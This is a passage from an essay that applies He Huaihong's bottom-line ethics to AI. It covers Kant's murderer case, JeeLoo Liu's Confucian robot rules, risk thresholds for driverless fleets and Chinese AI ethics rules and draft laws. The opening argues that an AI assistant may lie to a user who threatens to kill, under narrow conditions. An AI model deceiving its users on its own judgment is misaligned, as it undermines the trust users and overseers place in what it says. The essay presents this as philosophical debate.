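Kant discussed almost the same case in a 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie from philanthropy, and held that a person may not lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is. He Huaihong takes a good deal from Kant, but his own reasons support lying in this case. His ban on killing innocents is absolute, whereas his case against lying by governments is largely practical. If this reading is right, life comes before truthfulness, but that order is inferred and is not in the list of prohibitions.

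The priority also has to be narrow. A broad rule that life comes before truth would let a health app frighten smokers with invented test results, or let a government deceive the public whenever it feared unrest. A more defensible rule would allow the assistant to lie only to the person who threatens to kill, and only when the danger is immediate and no honest response would work.

Even then, the developer has to decide how much evidence of danger the assistant needs. Kant's householder decides what to tell one visitor, but a developer sets a policy for every conversation. Suppose the assistant holds a million conversations, ten of them with people who intend to kill. It recognises all ten, but also mistakes one harmless conversation in a thousand for a threat, perhaps because the user is writing a crime novel. It will then lie to about 1,000 harmless people to stop ten killers. Saving ten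 lives may well justify those lies, but users who learn of the policy will have some reason to doubt what the assistant tells them.

The philosopher JeeLoo Liu (刘纪璐) considered how robots should handle conflicts like this in "Confucian Robotic Ethics" (2017), which Hou summarises. She begins with the First Law from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. It forbids a robot to injure a human or to let a human come to harm through inaction. She tests it on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Every option breaks the law, so the robot may be unable to act at all. Liu proposes three rules instead, each drawn from a virtue in the *Analects*:

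- Loyalty: a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
- Reciprocity: when other options are available, it must not act in the way that people would find most unpleasant or least want.
- Humanity: it must help people who seek moral improvement, provided that this breaks neither of the other rules, and must refuse to help with immoral plans.

Under these rules, a robot driving the trolley diverts it because managing the trolley is its job, while a robot bystander does nothing. Neither would push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. When acting and not acting would both harm people, Liu generally wants the robot not to act.

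Her rules settle the trolley cases, but following them does not save the woman upstairs. The rule of humanity requires the assistant to refuse to help the husband, which is useless here, and her preference for inaction also counts against telling the lie.

Fang Xudong (方旭东) argues against Liu that a robot that puts its role first may become indifferent to morality. Fang contrasts such a robot with anyone who would rush to save the child at the well in Mencius's example, which He Huaihong also uses. He Huaihong gives priority to the duties that people owe as persons, so his theory supports a different order from Liu's, in which a role can add to the basic duties but cannot override them.

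### Ten expected deaths

Risk creates a different problem. In another invented case, a company plans to run driverless vehicles. Each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and the fleet will make ten million trips a year. If each trip can cause at most one death, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year. If the trips are also independent, the chance of a year without any deaths is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The company can be almost certain that its vehicles will kill people, although it wants nobody to die and cannot know who the victims will be.

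"Do not kill" does not settle whether the fleet may run. A ban on every act with some chance of causing a death would rule out ordinary driving and most surgery. Nobody could live by it, and He Huaihong wants a standard that everyone can meet. But if the rule forbade only intentional killing, the company could run vehicles a hundred times as dangerous and expect 1,000 deaths a year. The developer needs a threshold of acceptable risk between these extremes.

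A limit on the risk of each trip has different effects from a limit on total deaths. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per trip, total deaths can grow with the fleet, and 100 million trips a year would bring 100 expected deaths. A limit of one expected death a year would force the company to cut its service to a million trips or make each trip 100 times safer. But the same annual limit would let a small company recklessly make 1,000 trips with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death on each.

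In "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified the general difficulty. If a theory forbids acts only when the probability of killing an innocent person exceeds some limit, it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, because their combined probability exceeds the limit.

Comparing the fleet with human drivers helps only in part. Suppose human drivers would kill 20 people on the same trips. Banning the fleet would then lead to ten more deaths a year, which is hard to defend in a theory that aims to prevent the worst. But even with fewer deaths in total, the risk could be distributed unfairly. If passengers became much safer while pedestrians faced more danger, the company would be protecting its customers by endangering other people.

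He Huaihong's demand that the basic rules protect everyone equally conflicts with Liu's view that a driverless car should protect its passengers first because that is its role. Hou reports Liu's conclusion that such a car should not hit a tree and sacrifice its passengers, even to prevent the deaths of several pedestrians. Behind this conclusion is her practical worry that people may praise a car that would sacrifice its passengers for the greater good but refuse to buy one. Wu objects that a car might reasonably protect a child or a pregnant woman on the road before the people inside. Equal protection does not support Wu's special priorities either, but it means that buying a ticket gives a passenger no stronger claim to life than a pedestrian has.

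A workable threshold must therefore limit both the total risk and the share any one group bears. He Huaihong's theory leaves the details to public discussion, in which pedestrians should have a say alongside the company and its passengers. Participants would need crash data to estimate the risk and would still have to agree on how much risk people may impose on one another.

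## How "bottom line" is used in Chinese proposals for AI

底线 (bottom line) is an everyday Chinese word for a limit that someone refuses to cross, whether in a price negotiation or a moral argument. Chinese writers on AI often use it, but most mean either bottom-line thinking (底线思维), the leadership's method of preparing for the worst, or a red line (红线), an act or outcome that a rule forbids outright.

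### Preparing for the worst

In his 2015 Brookings talk, He Huaihong wondered whether Xi Jinping was thinking along the same lines as he was. He Huaihong was referring to Xi's warning that a country as big as China must avoid disastrous mistakes on fundamental issues. Xi had given such a warning in a speech to business leaders in Bali in October 2013. The phrase "minimum standards for thought" in the transcript is evidently the interpreter's version of bottom-line thinking. He Huaihong did not suggest that Xi had taken anything from him.

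Both men fear losses that nobody can reverse. But He Huaihong's ethics is about what each person owes to others, while bottom-line thinking is about the disasters a state must avoid, and the two can conflict. Suppose engineers find a serious flaw in the AI system that runs a city's power grid. A mayor who practises bottom-line thinking will arrange backup power and prepare the hospitals for a blackout. He may also hide the flaw if he thinks panic is the greater danger. He Huaihong's ban on lying counts against hiding it, whatever reaction the mayor expects from the public.

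The two approaches also depend on agreement to different degrees. He Huaihong supports his basic duties partly by pointing out that every civilization recognizes them. Liu Yidong (2024), in *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line thinking and the reconsideration of science and technology"), recommends bottom-line thinking for high-risk technologies such as AI because it lets people make decisions without consensus. This is useful because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a government can require an emergency shutdown switch before they settle the question. But a government that acts without agreement has to give the people bound by the rule another reason to accept it.

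### Red lines that depend on a test

Many red lines are technical thresholds, although they can look more like commandments. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), describe a framework from Concordia AI (安远), an AI safety organisation, that covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and risks to society as a whole. Developers identify such risks, set yellow and red lines for how much risk is tolerable, and then analyse whether a system has reached them. A developer might, for instance, draw a red line at a model's ability to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The model would have to be tested to find out whether it had crossed that line, while people know that murder is wrong without any test.

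Yang and colleagues think thresholds work for ordinary AI but will fail for superintelligence. They discuss Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. They argue that nobody could have estimated the probability of the danger in advance, because it built up over many exchanges that also changed the user. They propose a kind of contract between people and machines, in which software would detect ethical friction and suspend the disputed action until people decided what to do.

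They start from contract theory rather than bottom-line ethics, and the example shows a weakness in contract theory. A user who is deeply attached to a chatbot may agree with everything it suggests, so the software might detect no friction. A baseline duty to help people in danger would apply even if the user never complained.

### What the scholars would forbid

*The Bottom Line and Full Cycle of Ethical Embedding*, a 2022 conference paper by Chen, Guo and Zhang, has the title that sounds closest to He Huaihong's theory, but it has the least content of the proposals. Chen and colleagues want ethics built into every stage of a technology's life. Researchers would rehearse possible uses in advance, designers would provide for privacy and informed consent, and the public would give feedback once a product was in use. The bottom line applies at the company management stage, where firms are to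 determine an ethical boundary and hold their innovators to it. Chen and colleagues never specify what lies beyond that boundary. They justify the scheme by the uncertainty of new technologies and their capacity for great benefit and great harm. None of their four references is to He Huaihong.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, is far more specific. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance", 2025), he sets out from bottom-line thinking and asks how to avoid an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Ordinary risk control, he argues, covers only how a danger develops and what damage it does. He adds the source of the danger at the beginning and its later effects at the end. This gives him three standards:

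- Transparency: independent auditors must be able to trace a system's decisions, the system must show users its reasons, and data must carry a record from collection to deletion.
- Prevention: developers must plan for the worst case and install safeguards of several different kinds, such as a physical cut-off that the software cannot override.
- Blocking: the present generation must not pass on to its descendants the costs of AI's energy use, its ethical failures or its damage to human work.

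Some of the measures are sensible under any theory. For example, a city that manages its water and electricity with the latest algorithm would keep a simple offline version for emergencies. Others are drastic. If regulators anywhere detected an extreme danger, they could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until tests were complete. Models that can write code, which now include almost every leading language model, would be classed as high-risk and undergo monthly audits.

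Weng wants designers to treat the worst case as certain rather than improbable. This guards against complacency but makes it hard to choose between precautions, because a regulator with money to prevent only one of two disasters can't compare how likely they are. Weng's safety thresholds, however, are flexible. Developers would keep adjusting them as conditions changed, explain each adjustment to outside reviewers, and compensate users if safety or service declined. Technical limits may reasonably change in this way, but He Huaihong's baseline duties stay fixed, because improving a drone does not change what its operator owes to innocent people.

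Only the third standard rests on an absolute moral ban. Weng takes it from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that technology must not endanger the conditions in which later generations will live. Yet its enforcement measures include a rising tax on systems that use too much energy, and a charge on each new system towards repairing the ethical harm done by its predecessor. A company that can afford these charges may carry on, so part of the ban is no longer absolute. Weng's bottom line clearly comes from the literature on security and risk. His 32 references include an earlier Chinese study of "bottom-line" governance for technological security but nothing by He Huaihong, and his grant was for research on national security law.

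Zhang Rongnan (张容南), a philosopher at East China Normal University, made the proposal closest in substance to He Huaihong's ethics. She presented seven principles at a Shanghai conference on 12 September 2026, according to Yicai's *AI时代如何守护人类尊严* ("How to protect human dignity in the age of AI", 2026). She bases them on human dignity, which she thinks AI endangers when algorithms take away people's control of their lives, when companies extract and copy workers' experience, and when machines replace real relationships.

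Several of her principles are prohibitions. Courts, hospitals and employers may not leave decisive judgments entirely to an algorithm, and the people affected must be able to appeal to someone who is responsible. Companies may not turn a person's face, voice or body into a digital product without permission. They may not train models on users' private data without asking them again, or require users to give up privacy to get basic service. A robot may assist old people, children and patients, but may never be their only company, and governments may not use such robots as an excuse to cut spending on human carers. Zhang ended with a "bottom line of care" (关怀底线), meaning that vulnerable people must not receive only automated responses.

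Most of this fits He Huaihong's directive to treat people as people. But under one principle, AI would also preserve people's opportunities to practise their skills and judge for themselves, so that they do not lose the ability. By his distinction between norms and values, a society may require a hospital to keep a human reviewer, but an adult may decide for herself whether to keep up her map-reading. Yicai's account of the speech does not mention He Huaihong. This omission is weaker evidence than Weng's reference list, since a reporter may leave out a speaker's sources.

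Sun Xiaoxia (孙笑侠), a law professor at Zhejiang University, wants fewer prohibitions. In *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation", 2026), he argues that "risk anxiety" should not drive the drafting of an AI law. People who fear bias, unemployment, private data leaks and superintelligence tend to imagine them all happening together, though that is less likely than any one of them happening. He thinks the real danger is a mismatch between what a system can do, how well it can judge, and the task people give it. For example, a system that acts skilfully but cannot explain its actions may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital.

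Sun would therefore regulate by field. In courts and schools, human judgment comes before efficiency. In medicine, driving and military uses, a system must meet standards for both ability and judgment. In media and industry, efficiency may come first, as long as nobody breaches the bottom lines of copyright, authenticity and labour protection. This last arrangement resembles bottom-line ethics in setting a few fixed limits and leaving people free above them, but the content of the limits differs, because copyright is created by law and is not a duty that every civilization recognises. Sun appeals to legal principles such as proportionality, which forbids a government to use more force than its purpose needs, and does not cite He Huaihong.

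Yang and colleagues go further in weighing ethics against development. They sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with national strength in science and technology as the ultimate goal. They place privacy among the problems that engineers can largely solve, and fairness among those that hinder innovation and need cautious handling. He Huaihong would reverse the order, asking first whether an act wrongs someone and only then what would be lost by forbidding it.

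None of the AI proposals described here explicitly applies He Huaihong's term 底线伦理 (bottom-line ethics) to AI in the way Wang Zhengping applies it to teaching. In his essay on teachers, Wang defines their minimum professional morality as the 底线伦理 of teaching work, then asks which rules follow for that profession. Someone may have written a similar paper on AI, but the better-known uses of "bottom line" in the AI debate do not depend on such a paper.

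### What the official rules require

The government's texts mix absolute bans with aims that officials have to balance. An expert committee issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) treats them as soft law, which guides conduct without being legally binding. The committee asked for AI that advances human welfare, promotes fairness, protects privacy and security, and remains controllable, along with clearer accountability and better ethical education. It stated that "humans are the ultimately responsible entities", which agrees with what He Huaihong's theory implies about machines. The norms flatly prohibit using AI to endanger national security or public safety.

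He Huaihong would place the six requirements on different levels. A society can demand that everyone respect privacy, but advancing human welfare is a goal that people can always pursue further. In a 2022 position paper, which Di Toro also discusses, the foreign ministry comes closer to bottom-line thinking by asking governments to pay attention to "worst-case scenarios" and to identify ethical risks in advance.

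The clearest red lines are in binding rules about content. Interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bar companies from providing the public with systems that produce content inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. These prohibitions are not weighed against other goals, although the measures as a whole commit the state to giving development and security equal weight.

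In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules for reviewing AI research and invited comment. An article that October in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, *人工智能时代的科技伦理* ("Technology ethics in the age of AI", 2025), quoted the main provisions. Under the draft, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies would be responsible for ethics in their own AI work, and those able to set up a committee should do so. Reviewers would examine fairness, controllability, transparency, the traceability of responsibility and the qualifications of staff. Developers would have to keep logs so that an investigator could find where a fault arose and who was responsible.

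The ministry and nine other agencies issued the final trial measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). Xinhua's summary on the government's website, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), gives the focus of review as "human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness". Reviewers must also consider scientific and social value, and "whether the risks of artificial intelligence activities are reasonable", in the translation by GMT8 Press (2026).

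"Reasonable" calls for weighing. A committee may accept some danger for a sufficiently useful project, which no one may do with a ban on killing innocents. The firmer requirements concern procedure. An explanation of the measures in China Electronics News lists three kinds of work that need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
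- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health.

The institution's committee, or a service centre it has hired, does the first review. Experts appointed by local or central authorities then check it and reply within 30 days, and the committee makes the final decision. The committee must normally check the project again at least every six months. The measures also promise support for innovation and cheaper compliance for small firms. In May the ministry began a pilot programme in the regions with national AI innovation zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. Its stated concerns included algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI.

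Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly", 2026). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law had already added provisions on AI from 1 January, according to an update to Werner's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (2025).

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) reported this on 4 November, the day after the state planning agency held a press conference on its plans. The legislature's standing committee ended a session on 6 November without passing an AI statute. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities,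 and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The plans for a law give development a prominent place. In its 2026 programme, the State Council promises to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development", 2026). The legislature's plan is more tentative and calls for the relevant bodies to research and draft, without setting a date for any debate. Cities have moved first, and Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* ("Local governments explore AI legislation", 2026) describes their efforts as scouting the way for national rules. In July, Xiamen and Hangzhou each published draft regulations to promote the AI industry.

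In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for bottom-line thinking and for using existing laws to hold a "safety bottom line" (安全底线). He also wanted regulators to tolerate some errors and let companies test products under supervision. His bottom line limits how far experiments may go and is to be set through experience, whereas He Huaihong's baseline duties do not depend on such experience.

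### Evidence of influence

He Huaihong could have influenced these writers and officials. He was defending a moral minimum in the 1990s, long before Xi's speeches, and had published on AI by 2020. Cheng Li told the Brookings audience that He's work had transformed the public's understanding of China's moral troubles. But "bottom line" is a common term, and its use in these proposals doesn't show that they drew on He's work, even though he is well known.

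Better evidence of He Huaihong's influence would be a citation, or a text that adopted his distinctive claims, such as that basic duties take priority over ideals and bind officials and citizens equally. Weng, Sun, and Chen and colleagues do not cite him, and their arguments have other sources. Official rules rarely credit any philosopher, so his absence from them would prove little. The structure of the rules is more informative, because they list duties alongside aspirations and allow reviewers to weigh many of them against social benefit.

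So far, the link between He Huaihong's ethics and official AI policy is only a resemblance, which a common source may partly explain. Di Toro finds Confucian ideas of harmony and self-reflection in the 2021 norms, and He Huaihong draws on the same tradition.

### Who draws the line

A state that sets the bottom line can include its own security aims in it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the 2025 draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and explained in a note that review committees were to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". He Huaihong's minimum plainly covers the first requirement. The second protects a particular political arrangement, and a government could use it against people who have harmed nobody.

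The two aims combine in the second review for models that can mobilise opinion. One application might invent reports of bank failures to start a panic, while another might help villagers collect accurate evidence about a polluted river and organise a petition. Both can mobilise the public, so an official concerned only with stability might restrict both. Bottom-line ethics distinguishes them because the first deceives people, while the villagers using the second are exercising the freedom to speak that He Huaihong counts as part of the minimum. The ban on deception would also apply to a government department that used AI to fabricate news.

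Defenders of the rules can reply that disorder also kills people, and He Huaihong himself values social order because it protects life. That argument justifies stopping the false bank reports, but to stop the petition, officials would need evidence that it threatened lives and not merely their own reputations.

His first guideline, that the people set guidelines for the government, affects who judges that evidence. A government that met only the guideline's basic level could still draw every red line itself, and the villagers could only hope that officials listened. At the higher level, which is constitutional democracy, they could challenge the ban in court and vote against the people who imposed it.
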